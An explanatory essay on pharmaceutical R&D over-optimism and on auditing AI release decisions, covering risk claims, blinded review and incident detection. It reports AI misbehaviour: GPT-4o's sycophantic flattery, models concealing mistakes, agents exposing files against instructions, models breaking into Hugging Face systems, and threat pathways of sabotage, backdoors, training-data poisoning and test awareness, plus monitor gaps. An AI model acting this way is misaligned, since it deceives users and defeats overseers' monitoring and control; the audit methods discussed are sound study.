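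Benjamin and colleagues provide a better test of base rates. They compared the investigators' forecasts with a crude method that gave every trial the success rate of trials in general. This method had a Brier score of 0.14 for on-time closure, far better than the investigators' 0.52, and 0.26 for recruitment, against their 0.38. For the main result, it did no better than the investigators, who scored 0.25, the same as predicting 50% every time.

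The base rates were 48.3% for a positive result, 54.0% for recruitment and 27.3% for closure. Using them would have cut the average overestimates from 16, 36 and 59 points to 5, 11 and 14. The base rates were still too high, perhaps because the recruitment and closure figures came only from trials that had posted final numbers, which leaves out trials that were taking a long time to finish. The researchers also calculated those two rates after the investigators had made their forecasts, so nobody could have used these exact numbers at the time.

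A company can't make go/no-go decisions from base rates alone, since every similar project would get the same number. The investigators did know something about their own trials. When one trial had a positive result and another didn't, they had given the positive trial the higher probability about 76% of the time. A sensible method would start from the base rate and adjust it up or down using the evidence on each project.

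Novartis has developed a method of this kind for the end of phase II. Hampson, Bornkamp and colleagues (2021), in *Improving the assessment of the probability of success*, describe it. They define success as regulatory approval with effects strong enough for health systems to pay for the drug. The calculation goes as follows:

1. **Find the benchmark.** The team records features of the programme, such as the disease area and type of molecule. A model fitted to industry data then estimates how often similar programmes succeed. For one Novartis drug, already approved for other diseases, the benchmark was 68% for phase IIb (the later part of phase II), 70% for phase III and 88% for the regulator's decision.
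2. **Set a sceptical starting point.** Before using their own trial data, the analysts consider two possibilities: that the drug has no useful benefit, and that it works about as well as the company hopes. They weight these so that a standard set of trials would succeed as often as the benchmark implies. For the same drug, "no useful benefit" got a weight of 23%.
3. **Add the phase II results.** The analysts update the starting point with the company's data. A large trial with a strong result moves the estimate a long way, while a small trial leaves it close to the benchmark.
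4. **Simulate phase III.** A computer runs the planned trials thousands of times, using the range of drug effects that now seem plausible, and counts how often they succeed.
5. **Allow for safety.** Outside cancer, safety problems accounted for 15% of phase III failures. If 30% of similar programmes fail in phase III, the chance of avoiding a fatal safety problem is 1 − (0.30 × 0.15), or 95.5%.
6. **Score the remaining risks.** The team rates five other risks as low, medium or high, including a trial design that regulators may not accept and problems with manufacturing. Novartis used a survey of its senior staff, with 30 usable replies, to turn each combination of ratings into a number.

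Suppose 60% of the simulated phase III programmes succeed. The surveyed staff think that 80 in 100 programmes with this team's risk ratings would get through the final stage, compared with a typical 90. These are odds of 4 to 1 and 9 to 1, so the analysts multiply the benchmark odds by four-ninths. This lowers the benchmark from 88% (7.3 to 1) to about 77% (3.3 to 1). The overall probability of success is then 0.60 × 0.955 × 0.77, or 44%.

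The sceptical starting point corrects an error that doesn't depend on anyone's motives. Companies mostly take a drug into phase III when its phase II result looks good, and some results look good by luck. In an example from Hampson and colleagues, the phase II trial has 80% power to detect the target effect, but the drug's true effect is only half the target. The trial would reach statistical significance about 29% of the time, and when it did, the measured effect would average about 92% of the target. A team that took this result at face value would be far too optimistic. An earlier proposal, based on a small review of Pfizer's portfolio, was to take 10% off every phase II estimate. Here that would lower the average only to 83% of the target, and it would cut too much from the estimate for a drug with a large, convincing trial.

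The Novartis method still relies on expert judgment when phase III measures a different outcome from phase II. The Novartis drug's early trial had measured a biomarker, but phase III would count medical events and deaths, so the company asked four experts, three of them from the project team, how the biomarker results would translate into those outcomes. Hampson and colleagues' example illustrates the calculation but doesn't test its accuracy, so the case for the method still rests on inference from the general evidence on base rates.

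### Fixing stop criteria in advance

*Why is it hard to terminate failing projects in pharmaceutical R&D?* (Peck, Lendrem and colleagues, 2015) discusses the barriers to "quick-kill" strategies, which aim to end weak projects earlier. In a passage that Da Rin and colleagues quote, Peck, Lendrem and colleagues point out that companies accept late failures as part of a risky business and may praise the team for persevering. Someone who pushes a weak drug into phase II therefore has little to fear if it fails.

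Time already spent on a project also seems to make companies reluctant to stop it. In 2004 Pharmaceutical Executive's *Knowing When to Pull the Plug On Your Experimental Drug* quoted a Novartis vice-president as saying that "we always cling to products a year longer than we should". Guenzel and Liu (2024), in *Excess Commitment in R&D*, found a similar pattern in more than 10,000 clinical trial projects. They looked at trials that had met their goals, so that bad results wouldn't explain a decision to stop. The average trial phase finished nearly a year late, and a delay one standard deviation longer lowered the chance that a company would drop the project by 4.4 percentage points, from a baseline of 31%.

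Guenzel and Liu found no sign that delays reflected good news, such as a team using the time to test more doses. Delays had no significant relationship with the number of doses, outside estimates of the drug's chance of approval, or expected sales. The researchers also isolated the delays caused by crowding at trial sites, which should have no bearing on a drug's quality, and found an effect of similar size.

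It is less clear whether companies were wrong to continue. Delayed projects crowded out new ones. But the drugs that reached the market because companies continued didn't cause significantly more adverse events, and some treated diseases that had few or no other treatments.

The obvious remedy is for a company to write down, before a trial begins, what result would make it stop. A rule such as "stop unless at least 30% of patients respond" prevents the team from continuing just because it has already spent four years on the drug. A guest column in Clinical Leader (2026) recommends such thresholds for efficacy and durability but doesn't test them. Guenzel and Liu didn't compare companies that had these rules with companies that lacked them.

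AstraZeneca's 2014 review gives a rough idea of how many failures a stricter evidence threshold could prevent. According to a passage quoted by Da Rin and colleagues, 5 of the 28 projects that failed in phase II for lack of efficacy had entered that phase on weak clinical evidence. A perfectly enforced rule requiring stronger clinical evidence would therefore have prevented at most 18% of those failures, and hindsight bias probably inflates that figure. The same rule might have stopped some drugs that went on to work.

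There is some evidence that successful companies stop more projects early. Disruptor League's *The Terminator Effect* (2014) reports an analysis of 842 molecules, 205 of which won approval. Of 18 attributes, a high rate of termination before phase II correlated most strongly with success. This can't show that stopping early caused the success, since having plenty of good candidates also makes it easier for a company to drop more of them.

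### Using assessors from outside the project team

An outside assessor has no personal stake in a project but may share the insiders' beliefs about it. Benjamin and colleagues mention an earlier study of neurology trials in which co-investigators were no more optimistic about the treatment than independent experts. If that holds more widely, over-optimism comes partly from beliefs shared across a field, and a company won't get rid of it by inviting other specialists from the same field.

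Guenzel and Liu found more encouraging evidence that the effect of delays on termination was about twice as large when the same chief executive was in charge at the start and end of the trial phase as when a new one had taken over. A difference that large would arise by chance about 6% of the time if changing the chief executive had no effect. But new chief executives often arrive with orders to cut costs, and in a large company they have little direct involvement in most go/no-go meetings. The result is consistent with people finding it easier to stop projects they didn't start, but it doesn't test independent review.

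When a company licenses a drug from a smaller firm, its staff assess a project they didn't invent. Da Rin and colleagues found that 34.7% of licensed projects got through phase II, compared with 24.8% of projects that companies had developed themselves. Better selection probably explains some of the difference. But licensing contracts also make it harder to drop a drug for purely commercial reasons, which raises the success rate even without better scientific judgment.

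Eli Lilly took separation further with Chorus, a small, separately run unit that takes compounds through early trials to find out quickly and cheaply whether they are worth pursuing. Its staff hand over the compounds that succeed, so they have less reason to keep developing doubtful ones. The design is sensible, but Chorus also runs leaner trials than a conventional development team, so its results can't isolate the effect of independence.

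Review panels have biases too. *The Sequence Effect in Panel Decisions* reports that R&D panels are less likely to fund a project if they funded the previous one. *Trends, challenges, and success factors in pharmaceutical portfolio management*, a 2023 review, lists "champion bias" among the problems portfolio managers most often face, and expert input and diverse teams among the remedies they use. It does not show how well those remedies work against bias.

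### Changing what managers are paid for

Many drug companies have rewarded managers for moving projects forward. Da Rin and colleagues studied 42 large companies and 3,802 drug projects from 2006 to 2020, and took executive pay data from company filings. In 2000, 14% of the companies tied some executive pay to research goals, such as the number of projects advancing to the next phase. By 2020, 69% did. At Amgen, research goals determined 30% of the 2020 annual bonus, including 10% for advancing the early pipeline.

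If such bonuses lead managers to push weak projects forward, the damage should be greatest where managers know more about a project than their superiors do. Da Rin and colleagues argue that managers have this advantage at the entry to phase II, when evidence is still limited and everyone expects many failures. They used licensed drugs as a comparison group because those face close scrutiny before the company pays for them.

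The phase II results were as expected. At companies without this kind of pay, internal projects were 3 to 11 percentage points more likely to get through the phase than comparable licensed ones, depending on the statistical model, but at companies with it they were 9 to 13 points less likely. The pay schemes were therefore associated with a drop of 12 to 25 points in the success rate of internal projects relative to licensed ones, which is very large given that only about 30% of all projects get through the phase. Annual bonuses accounted for most of the effect. Long-term share awards had a weaker effect that was mostly not statistically significant.

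Internal projects at companies with these bonuses were also somewhat more likely to pass phase I, relative to licensed ones, although the difference was significant in only half of the models. Since the same companies' internal projects then did worse in phase II, it seems more likely that managers were letting weaker drugs through than that the bonuses had made research more productive.

Companies with poor phase II results might have introduced the bonuses to fix them, so Da Rin and colleagues compared the years before and after each company introduced them. The gap between internal and licensed projects showed no clear trend beforehand and widened afterwards. Internal pipelines also grew from a median of six projects, by about one project after four years and two after nine. The main result held when they excluded projects that companies had dropped for business reasons, and differences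 in how well companies chose their licensed drugs didn't explain it.

This is the best evidence for any of the five practices, but it has important limitations. Companies chose when to change pay and may have changed other things at the same time. The filings describe executives' bonuses, but the decision to advance a drug often depends on more junior staff. The study also measured the effect of introducing these bonuses. It is reasonable to guess that removing them would undo the damage, but the study did not test that.

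Da Rin and colleagues also had no record of what the managers believed, so their study can't show whether incentives biased the managers' estimates or the managers knowingly advanced weak drugs. The same question remains open for Lilly's commercially driven programmes. Hal Barron, then head of research at the drug company GSK, said "If you reward progression, you will get progression", which covers both explanations.

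The table grades each practice by how well the evidence supports the claim that it reduces over-optimism.

| Practice | Type of evidence | Size of effect | Bias measured before and after a change? | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring forecasts and returning the scores | One-off scoring by Benjamin and colleagues, with no test of feedback | Unknown; the overestimates to correct were 16 to 59 points | No | Low |
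| Starting from base rates | Comparison of investigators' forecasts with base rates for the same events | Overestimates fall to 5 to 14 points, but the Brier score for the main result doesn't improve | No | Moderate for recruitment and timing, low for whether a drug works |
| Fixing stop criteria in advance | Evidence from Guenzel and Liu that companies are reluctant to stop delayed projects | Unknown; at most 18% of phase II efficacy failures in AstraZeneca's review | No | Low |
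| Using outside assessors | Comparison of new and continuing chief executives; one study in which independent experts were no less optimistic | Delays have about half the effect under a new chief executive | No | Low |
| Ending pay for progression | Before-and-after study by Da Rin and colleagues of companies that introduced such pay | Introducing it went with a relative drop of 12 to 25 points in phase II success | Success rates only, and only for introducing the pay | Moderate that the pay does harm, low to moderate that ending it helps |

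## Reconstructing what was decided and what risk was estimated

Eli Lilly could evaluate 26 years of forecasts because its staff had recorded a numerical forecast for each project at the time. An auditor of AI releases will usually have only the published documents, internal messages, and the memories of people who now know how things turned out. Most of the early work is therefore reconstruction, and the auditor should finish it before anyone gathers data on outcomes.

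### List every decision

The auditor picks a period, such as 2026, and lists every release decision the developer made in it. The list should come from approval records and from logs of which models ran on the company's servers, because an audit that starts from the cases people remember will consist mostly of releases that went badly. Suppose 24 of a developer's 30 decisions were releases, and four of those releases went badly. An auditor who examines only those four and two famous successes will conclude that two-thirds of releases fail, when the true figure is one in six.

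Press releases are also a poor source. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then one of the main models behind ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company had not proactively announced the update because it expected the change to be fairly subtle. If the update had gone well, a list compiled from announcements would have omitted it.

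Delays and refusals need their own entries. If staff estimate a 12% chance of a serious incident, and the company holds the model back for three weeks to improve the safeguards, then releases it when the estimate is down to 3%, the company has made two decisions. Listing only the release would give the impression that nobody had been worried.

Here is part of such a list for Anthropic in 2026. The entries for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 come from Anthropic's shared *System Card* (2026) for both models, and those for Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 come from each model's own *System Card* (2026). The entry for Model 2 relies on The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

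| Model | Date | Decision | Anthropic's rating of alignment risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February | Release | Very low but not negligible |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Spring | Release to a limited set of partners | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June | General release with extra safeguards | Very low, but higher than before Mythos Preview |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 9 June | Release to vetted partners only | Same as Fable 5 |
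| Claude Sonnet 5 | 30 June | Release | Very low, but higher than for previous Sonnet models |
| Claude Opus 5 | 24 July | Release | No new concerns compared with Fable 5 |
| Model 2 | By 15 July | Internal use only | Low, in the August Risk Report |

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, but they need separate rows because Anthropic released Fable 5 to everyone with cybersecurity and biology filters, and Mythos 5 to a few partners without them. Opus 4.6 should also have two rows, since Anthropic's staff used it before the public did.

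The list should also include the reason people gave for each decision at the time, because withholding a model for lack of a commercial use isn't evidence of caution. Model 2, for example, is somewhat more capable than Mythos 5 but has been kept inside the company. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the commentator thezvi (2026) suggests that it may be highly specialised for internal work, too dangerous to release, or likely to speed up other developers.

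### Freeze the file

For each decision, the auditor collects what people at the company knew on that date, and then locks the file so that nobody can add to it. It should contain:

- **Drafts of the risk assessment, with their edit history.** If "we cannot rule this out" became "unlikely" two days before launch, the auditor needs to see both versions.
- **Test results as they stood**, along with any tests that staff planned but didn't run.
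- **Dissents**, including informal ones in chat messages.
- **Deadlines**, such as a launch date promised to a customer or a rival's expected release. These matter later, when the auditor asks about motive.
- **A note of what the approver saw.** A warning that stayed in an engineer's inbox is evidence about the company's review process, but not about the approver's judgment.

Someone outside the release team should keep the locked copy and record its hash, a short code computed from the file's contents that changes if anyone edits the file. For old decisions, the auditor will have to rebuild the file from version histories and email. Interviews can fill gaps, but the auditor should mark them as recollections because hindsight bias affects what people remember.

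Published documents can also change. When Anthropic published its system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June, the executive summary described the alignment risk as "low". On 25 June the company changed this to "very low" to match the body of the document. The original wording was probably a clerical error, and Anthropic recorded the correction in a changelog. But an auditor who took the estimate from the summary before 25 June would have recorded a different one from an auditor who did so afterwards.

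Test results change too. In one of Anthropic's tests, a model tries to make a small language model train faster, and the speed-up is its score. In June the company found that earlier runs had used different kinds of processor, so it repeated them on a fixed one. The score for Opus 4.7 rose from 35 times faster to 51, and Mythos Preview's rose from 42 to 61. An auditor judging the decision to release Opus 4.7 has to use 35, the score Anthropic had published for it. The corrected score belongs in a separate folder, for checking whether the estimate was accurate. The error probably didn't affect the decision, because Anthropic treats any speed-up above four times as equivalent to several hours of skilled human work, and both scores are far above that.

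The date of a dissent also matters. In March, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that Opus 4.6 was unlikely to commit sabotage. It agreed with the overall rating but thought the alignment tests might have missed problems because the model could sometimes tell it was being tested. It also pointed to some minor misbehaviour the tests hadn't caught. The public had been using the model for weeks by then, so the review counts as later evidence. The auditor should then look for anyone inside Anthropic who raised the same concern before the launch.

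A developer can set a cut-off date for the evidence it includes in a risk report. In its pilot risk report, Anthropic (2025) left out most of the evidence that emerged after it deployed Claude Opus 4.

### Turn each risk claim into something checkable

A checkable claim specifies an event, a population, a probability or range, and an observation window. "We don't expect serious misuse" specifies none of these. A usable version would be "there is a 1% to 3% chance that at least one customer, out of everyone with access, uses the model to break into a company's network within 180 days of release".

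In its February 2026 Risk Report, for example, Anthropic judged the risk of catastrophic outcomes substantially enabled by Opus 4.6's misaligned actions to be "very low but not negligible".

**Event.** By "catastrophic" Anthropic means harms on the scale of existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems. Release decisions probably would not be audited after such an event. But Anthropic also describes eight pathways to catastrophe, such as the model planting backdoors in code, poisoning the training data of later models, or tampering with safety experiments. It expects the overwhelming majority of the risk to come through these or similar events, which an investigator could detect. The auditor might therefore define the event as a confirmed case in which Opus 4.6, without instructions from anyone, sabotaged code, data or research and the sabotage got past review. This is broader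 than Anthropic's claim, since some sabotage that gets past review would not greatly affect the risk of catastrophe.

The obvious population to check is use of the model within Anthropic, because the company expects a substantial share of the risk to come from there. Its claim also covers use by governments and other AI developers, but its automatic monitors don't extend to use outside the company, and an auditor would probably find little there. Anthropic also says the same phrase would hold for the whole industry if every developer had similar models and practices, but no outcome can test that because it is hypothetical.

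**Window.** The phrase sets no time limit, so the auditor has to choose one and record that they chose it. Six months is reasonable because Anthropic expected to publish a new report every three to six months.

**Probability.** Here there are at least two defensible readings.

On the likelihood reading, the phrase describes the chance that sabotage happens. "Very low" might mean below 1% and "not negligible" above 0.1%.

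On the expected-harm reading, "very low but not negligible" describes how much the possibility of sabotage adds to the chance of a catastrophe. Anthropic reasons this way in a footnote, where it treats sabotage that makes a catastrophe 50% more likely as about half as harmful as the catastrophe itself. The August Risk Report, as thezvi describes it, explicitly equates risk with total expected harm. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is otherwise 2%, and successful sabotage would raise it to 3%. A 5% chance of successful sabotage then adds 5% of one percentage point, or 1 in 2,000. If "very low but not negligible" means an addition of between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000, the chance of successful sabotage in this example is between 1% and 10%.

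The auditor should record both:

| | Likelihood reading | Expected-harm reading |
|---|---|---|
| Original words | "very low but not negligible", February 2026 | The same |
| Event | Confirmed sabotage by Opus 4.6 that got past review | The same |
| Population | All use inside Anthropic | The same |
| Window | Six months (auditor's choice) | The same |
| Chance of the event | 0.1% to 1% | 1% to 10% |
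| Assumption | The phrase refers to the chance of sabotage | The phrase refers to the added chance of catastrophe; 2% background risk, raised by half |

The two ranges differ by a factor of ten, and the wording doesn't show which is right. The auditor should score both, and if the result depends on which one is used, has to report that the claim was too vague to settle the matter. Two people who don't know the outcomes should write the readings independently. They can ask the people who made the claim what they meant, but should note the date of the answer, because someone may sincerely remember having meant 0.1% after six months without an incident, or 10% after an incident.

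Some claims rank risks without quantifying them. In its risk update for Mythos Preview, Anthropic called the overall risk "very low, but higher than for previous models". The auditor can record that Anthropic estimated a higher risk for Mythos Preview than for Opus 4.6, and later check whether the models Anthropic considered riskier caused more trouble.

Readers also need to know whether a rating is a best guess or a cautious upper limit. In August Anthropic raised its misalignment rating from "very low" to "low". In the later system card for Fable 5.1, Anthropic attributed the change to greater uncertainty after recent disclosures of incidents. According to thezvi, Anthropic's detailed argument in August still pointed to "very low", and the company chose "low" out of caution. The February rating may therefore have been a best guess and the August rating an upper limit, so Anthropic's central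 estimate may not have risen.

Many past claims can't be made checkable this way. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, graded the safety frameworks of 12 developers on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. All 12 scored below 25% on defining a risk tolerance, the maximum risk a company will accept, which should be stated as a probability and a severity. Their thresholds often used words like "severe" and "acceptable" without any measurable condition.

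Suppose a developer promises to keep the risk of severe cyberattacks at an acceptable level, and six months after a release, someone uses the model to shut down a hospital's records system for two days. An auditor can't judge whether the developer kept its promise unless someone wrote down, before the release, whether such an attack would count as severe and whether a 3% chance of it would be acceptable.

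These grades describe what companies had published in 2025, and some frameworks have changed since. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that documented commitments may not reflect what companies do in practice, and a developer could have precise numbers in its internal files. But an auditor working from public documents should expect to be unable to score most claims, and should report how many could not be scored. If a developer made 40 risk claims and only ten can be scored, good results on those ten are weak evidence about the other 30, particularly if staff tend to write more vaguely when they are worried.

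### Keep the outcome from the people judging the decision

Judging whether a release was reasonable is separate from scoring the risk estimate, and the reviewers who judge it should not know what happened afterwards. Besides hindsight bias, reviewers are prone to *outcome bias*, which means they tend to think worse of a decision that turned out badly, even if they know the exact odds.

*Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) showed in a series of experiments that people rate the same decision lower when they learn it turned out badly. In one experiment, 20 students read about a 55-year-old man with chest pain. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and add about five years to his life expectancy, but 8% of patients died from it. His doctor decided to operate. The students rated the quality of the doctor's thinking from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly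 correct). Their average rating was 0.85 when they read that the operation had succeeded and −0.05 when they read that the man had died, although the doctor had known the same things in both versions. Across seven pairs of medical cases, the average difference was 0.70 points.

Telling reviewers to ignore the outcome is unlikely to be enough. Baron and Hershey asked the last eight students whether they should have taken outcomes into account. Seven said no but still showed the bias. The sample was tiny, but Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the bypass case with 692 people in a preregistered study and found a larger effect. They showed each person only one version, which is closer to an auditor's position, whereas the original students rated both and many remembered and repeated their earlier answer. The bias again appeared among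 people who said that outcomes shouldn't count.

Outcome bias also affects judgments about risks that people decline to take. In another of Baron and Hershey's experiments, people rated a decision to turn down the riskier of two gambles more highly if they learned that the gamble would have lost. So if a developer withholds a model and a rival's similar model then causes an incident, reviewers will probably judge the decision to withhold too generously.

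None of these people were professional auditors, and they read one paragraph, whereas an auditor would read hundreds of pages. Trained reviewers might do better. But blinding takes little effort, and knowledge of outcomes affects careful reviews too. In its March review of Opus 4.6, METR wrote that weeks of public use without a major incident had made it more confident in its conclusion. Using that evidence was sensible for estimating the risk in March, but a reviewer judging the February decision can't use it.

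Baron and Hershey themselves give the best argument against blinding. If reviewers don't know everything the decision-maker knew, a bad outcome is a clue that something was wrong, especially if the decision-maker has a reason to hide it, as a company under audit may well have. The solution is to review in two stages. Reviewers first judge the decision from the frozen file and lock in their ratings. They then learn the outcome, look for documents that the file should have contained, and record any change to the ratings along with the evidence for it. They can lower a rating at this stage only if they find a warning that was missing from the file.

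Removing the model's name and mixing cases that turned out well with cases that turned out badly may be enough to keep reviewers from knowing the outcome of an obscure decision, though they should still say whether they recognised the case. Blinding probably won't work for famous decisions.

### OpenAI's GPT-4o update

The GPT-4o update is one of the famous cases, but it is useful for practising the other steps because OpenAI published a frank account of its decision a week later.

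OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The new version was noticeably *sycophantic*, meaning it tried too hard to please. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong and changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

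A file frozen on 24 April would have contained the following evidence:

- **Tests.** The update generally did well on OpenAI's standard sets of test prompts, including those for behaviour.
- **Trial users.** OpenAI had given the update to a small number of users and compared their reactions with other people's. They seemed to like it.
- **Expert testers.** Some of the staff who tried the model by hand thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off. None explicitly flagged sycophancy, and some were more concerned about its tone and style.
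- **A gap.** Staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, but no pre-release test measured it.

OpenAI says it had to decide whether to withhold the update solely because of the expert testers' subjective impressions, even though the test and trial results were good. It decided to launch because trial users had responded well, and later called this "the wrong call".

The trial users' approval was weaker evidence than it looked. OpenAI had trained the update partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users, and it also used ratings of this kind as one of its measures in trials. A model trained to get thumbs-ups will tend to get them in a trial, whether it has become more helpful or just more flattering. The people making the decision could have worked this out on 24 April. OpenAI later said that the ratings and other changes had together weakened the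 main training signal that kept sycophancy in check, but that explanation is evidence from after the decision.

It is harder to say how much weight the expert testers' unease deserved. If they thought most updates felt slightly off, OpenAI was right to discount it. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since May 2024, so an auditor with a full list of release decisions could look up what testers had said about the others. OpenAI's account doesn't include those comments.

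OpenAI also had options besides launching and withholding. It could have waited a few days, asked the testers what was bothering them, and written a quick test for a problem its staff already knew about. The existing version of GPT-4o was working, so a short delay would probably have done little harm. A reviewer could reasonably criticise the decision on these grounds without knowing how it turned out.

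OpenAI's account doesn't include a risk estimate. The closest thing is the company's expectation that the update would be "fairly subtle". An auditor could define the event as OpenAI reversing the update because of the model's behaviour, the population as everyone who received it, and the window as 30 days, but would have to leave the probability blank. It can't be inferred from the decision to launch, since OpenAI's staff might have launched at a 2% risk or a 20% one. Reviewers can still assess the decision, but they can't score calibration without a probability.

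The account also leaves out the test scores, the number of trial users and testers, the name of whoever made the final decision, and whether there was a deadline. OpenAI wrote it after the update had failed, so it was describing the testers' impressions with hindsight when it said they "were hinting at something important". An auditor would therefore want the original notes.

OpenAI then changed how it approves updates. Until then, the safety tests that could block a launch had mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. The company said it would treat problems such as deception, hallucination, unreliability and personality as reasons to block a launch, even if the evidence was only qualitative and the trial results were good. It began adding tests for sycophancy to its release process and planned to let volunteers try some updates early. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on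 testing and to announce even small updates, along with their known limitations.

An auditor can check OpenAI's promise to block launches on qualitative evidence. The auditor would need a list of every ChatGPT update since May 2025, the testers' notes on each, and a count of how often OpenAI delayed or stopped a launch because testers objected even though the metrics looked good.

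## Finding out what happened after the decision

People who did not prepare the frozen files should collect the outcomes. They need to find every harm or malfunction linked to a model during its observation window, and they will usually have seven kinds of evidence.

| Source | What it shows | What it misses | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usage logs | What users asked and what the model did on the developer's servers | What users did with the answers; sessions the developer didn't keep | The developer |
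| Misuse reports | Crimes and attacks that investigators traced to an account | Users who hid their purpose or split the work between services | The developer, sometimes the police |
| Incident databases | Harms that reached the press or the courts | Harms whose victims never learned that AI was involved | Researchers and volunteers |
| Outside researchers' findings | Flaws that people can find by probing the public model | Use inside the company; how often a flaw leads to harm | The researchers, though the developer may delay publication |
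| User complaints | Behaviour that annoys or frightens users | Behaviour users enjoy, such as flattery; harm to other people | The developer |
| Rollbacks | Failures bad enough for the developer to withdraw a model or update | Failures the developer decided to tolerate | The developer |
| Emergency fixes | Problems the developer repaired in a hurry | Problems nobody noticed | The developer |

The developer controls five of the seven, and outsiders can't easily fill the gaps. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) points out that a company's own teams can inspect the model and its training, while outside researchers usually see only how it responds to the inputs they send. Even outsiders' discoveries may pass through the company. Under OpenAI's policy on software vulnerabilities, its security team grades the severity of each report and asks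 the finder not to publicise the details while it works on a fix. This is sensible because publishing an unrepaired flaw would help attackers, but it means an auditor needs the log of reports received as well as the published reports.

Public sources are weakest on how often harm occurs. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found many documented cases of scams, fraud and blackmail using AI, but little systematic data on how common or severe they are.

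The auditor also needs to know how much people used the model, and for what. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, illustrate this with Claude 3 Haiku, an old Anthropic model. In tests, it refused 97.8% of requests in the self-harm category and 84.8% of those for sexual content, so the second kind got through about seven times as often. In a collection of real chatbot conversations, requests for sexual content were also about 120 times as common. Multiplying the two gives roughly 800 times as many unrefused requests for sexual content. (The paper prints a lower figure for sexual content than its own formula gives.)

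### Incidents nobody found

Suppose a developer's monitoring finds 20% of serious incidents, and the outcome record contains five. The best estimate of the true number is 5 ÷ 0.20, or 25, though any total between about 11 and 50 could plausibly have produced five recorded cases. If the developer had predicted six incidents, its forecast would look excellent against the five recorded, but the best estimate is about four times what it predicted.

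Weak detection can also make a bad risk estimate look accurate. Suppose fifty releases, each with an estimated 2% risk of a serious incident, lead to five such incidents. Monitoring that finds 20% of incidents will record only one, which is the number the estimates predicted.

To correct for this, the auditor has to estimate the detection rate, for example by running known examples of bad behaviour past the monitors and counting how many they flag. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a similar test. Staff replayed a small set of internal tasks on which a model had misbehaved, this time with new safeguards. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour than before, though OpenAI gave no percentage, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. But the tasks came from misbehaviour that OpenAI had already found, so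 the test can't show how well the safeguards detect kinds that nobody had noticed.

Another way to estimate the total number of incidents is to compare two sources. Suppose monitoring finds ten incidents and user complaints reveal eight, with two incidents on both lists. Monitoring caught two of the eight incidents that users reported, or 25%. If it caught the same share of all incidents, the true total is about 40, although the two lists contain only 16 between them. This estimate assumes the two sources are independent, but both probably pick up the most conspicuous cases, which makes the overlap too large and the estimated total too low.

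The detection rate can also change partway through the window. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) disclosed that the company had focused its monitoring on the uses it considered riskiest and had not covered every run in which a model could use tools. The company then extended the monitoring to all reinforcement-learning runs and evaluations with tools for its more capable models, and later to all use of Astra with tools. Monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers, which helps explain why a company might leave gaps.

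If 25 incidents occur every quarter and detection improves from 20% to 80%, the recorded number rises from 5 to 20 even though the models behave no worse. The auditor should therefore note when monitoring changed and, if the developer has kept its old logs, run the new monitors on them.

### Deciding what counts

Auditors should define severity levels before they see any incidents. Developers' own definitions are often unsuitable. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI's framework defines systemic risk by single incidents that could cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage. An audit that counted only such incidents would nearly always find none. AI safety benchmarks don't offer a ready-made scale either. Of the 210 that Yu and colleagues reviewed, only 36 distinguish between levels of severity, and 14 of those give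 a principled reason for the levels they use.

An auditor could use OpenAI's threshold as the top level and add three levels below it. The examples come from *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026).

| Level | Definition | Example from OpenAI's disclosures |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | More than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident | None |
| 3 | A death, a serious injury or a break-in at an outside organisation | Models broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems |
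| 2 | Files exposed or systems entered without permission, with no known lasting harm | Agents put a workbook on public hosting sites after instructions to use only local files |
| 1 | The model breaks a rule or hides a mistake, with no effect outside its task | A model in training tried to conceal its mistakes |

The auditor should set two cutoff dates, one for incidents to happen and a later one for people to discover them. These could be 180 and 360 days after the decision. The earliest of the six incidents that OpenAI disclosed in September 2026 had happened in October 2025. OpenAI's staff may have known about it much sooner, but an outside auditor who stopped checking the public record after six months would have missed it.

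The auditor should record the number of users or sessions as well as the number of days, because access to a model can change during the window. For example, the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* reports that the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest frontier models. If a model loses half its users a month into the window, fewer incidents are likely whether or not the original estimate was accurate.

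Two adjudicators should then rate each case separately, without seeing the developer's risk estimate or each other's ratings, and a third should settle disagreements. At least one of the first two should come from outside the company. They should publish how often they agreed, corrected for chance. If each rates 80% of cases as minor and 20% as serious, they will agree on 68% by chance (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). Agreement on 34 of 40 cases, or 85%, is only about halfway between chance and perfect agreement.

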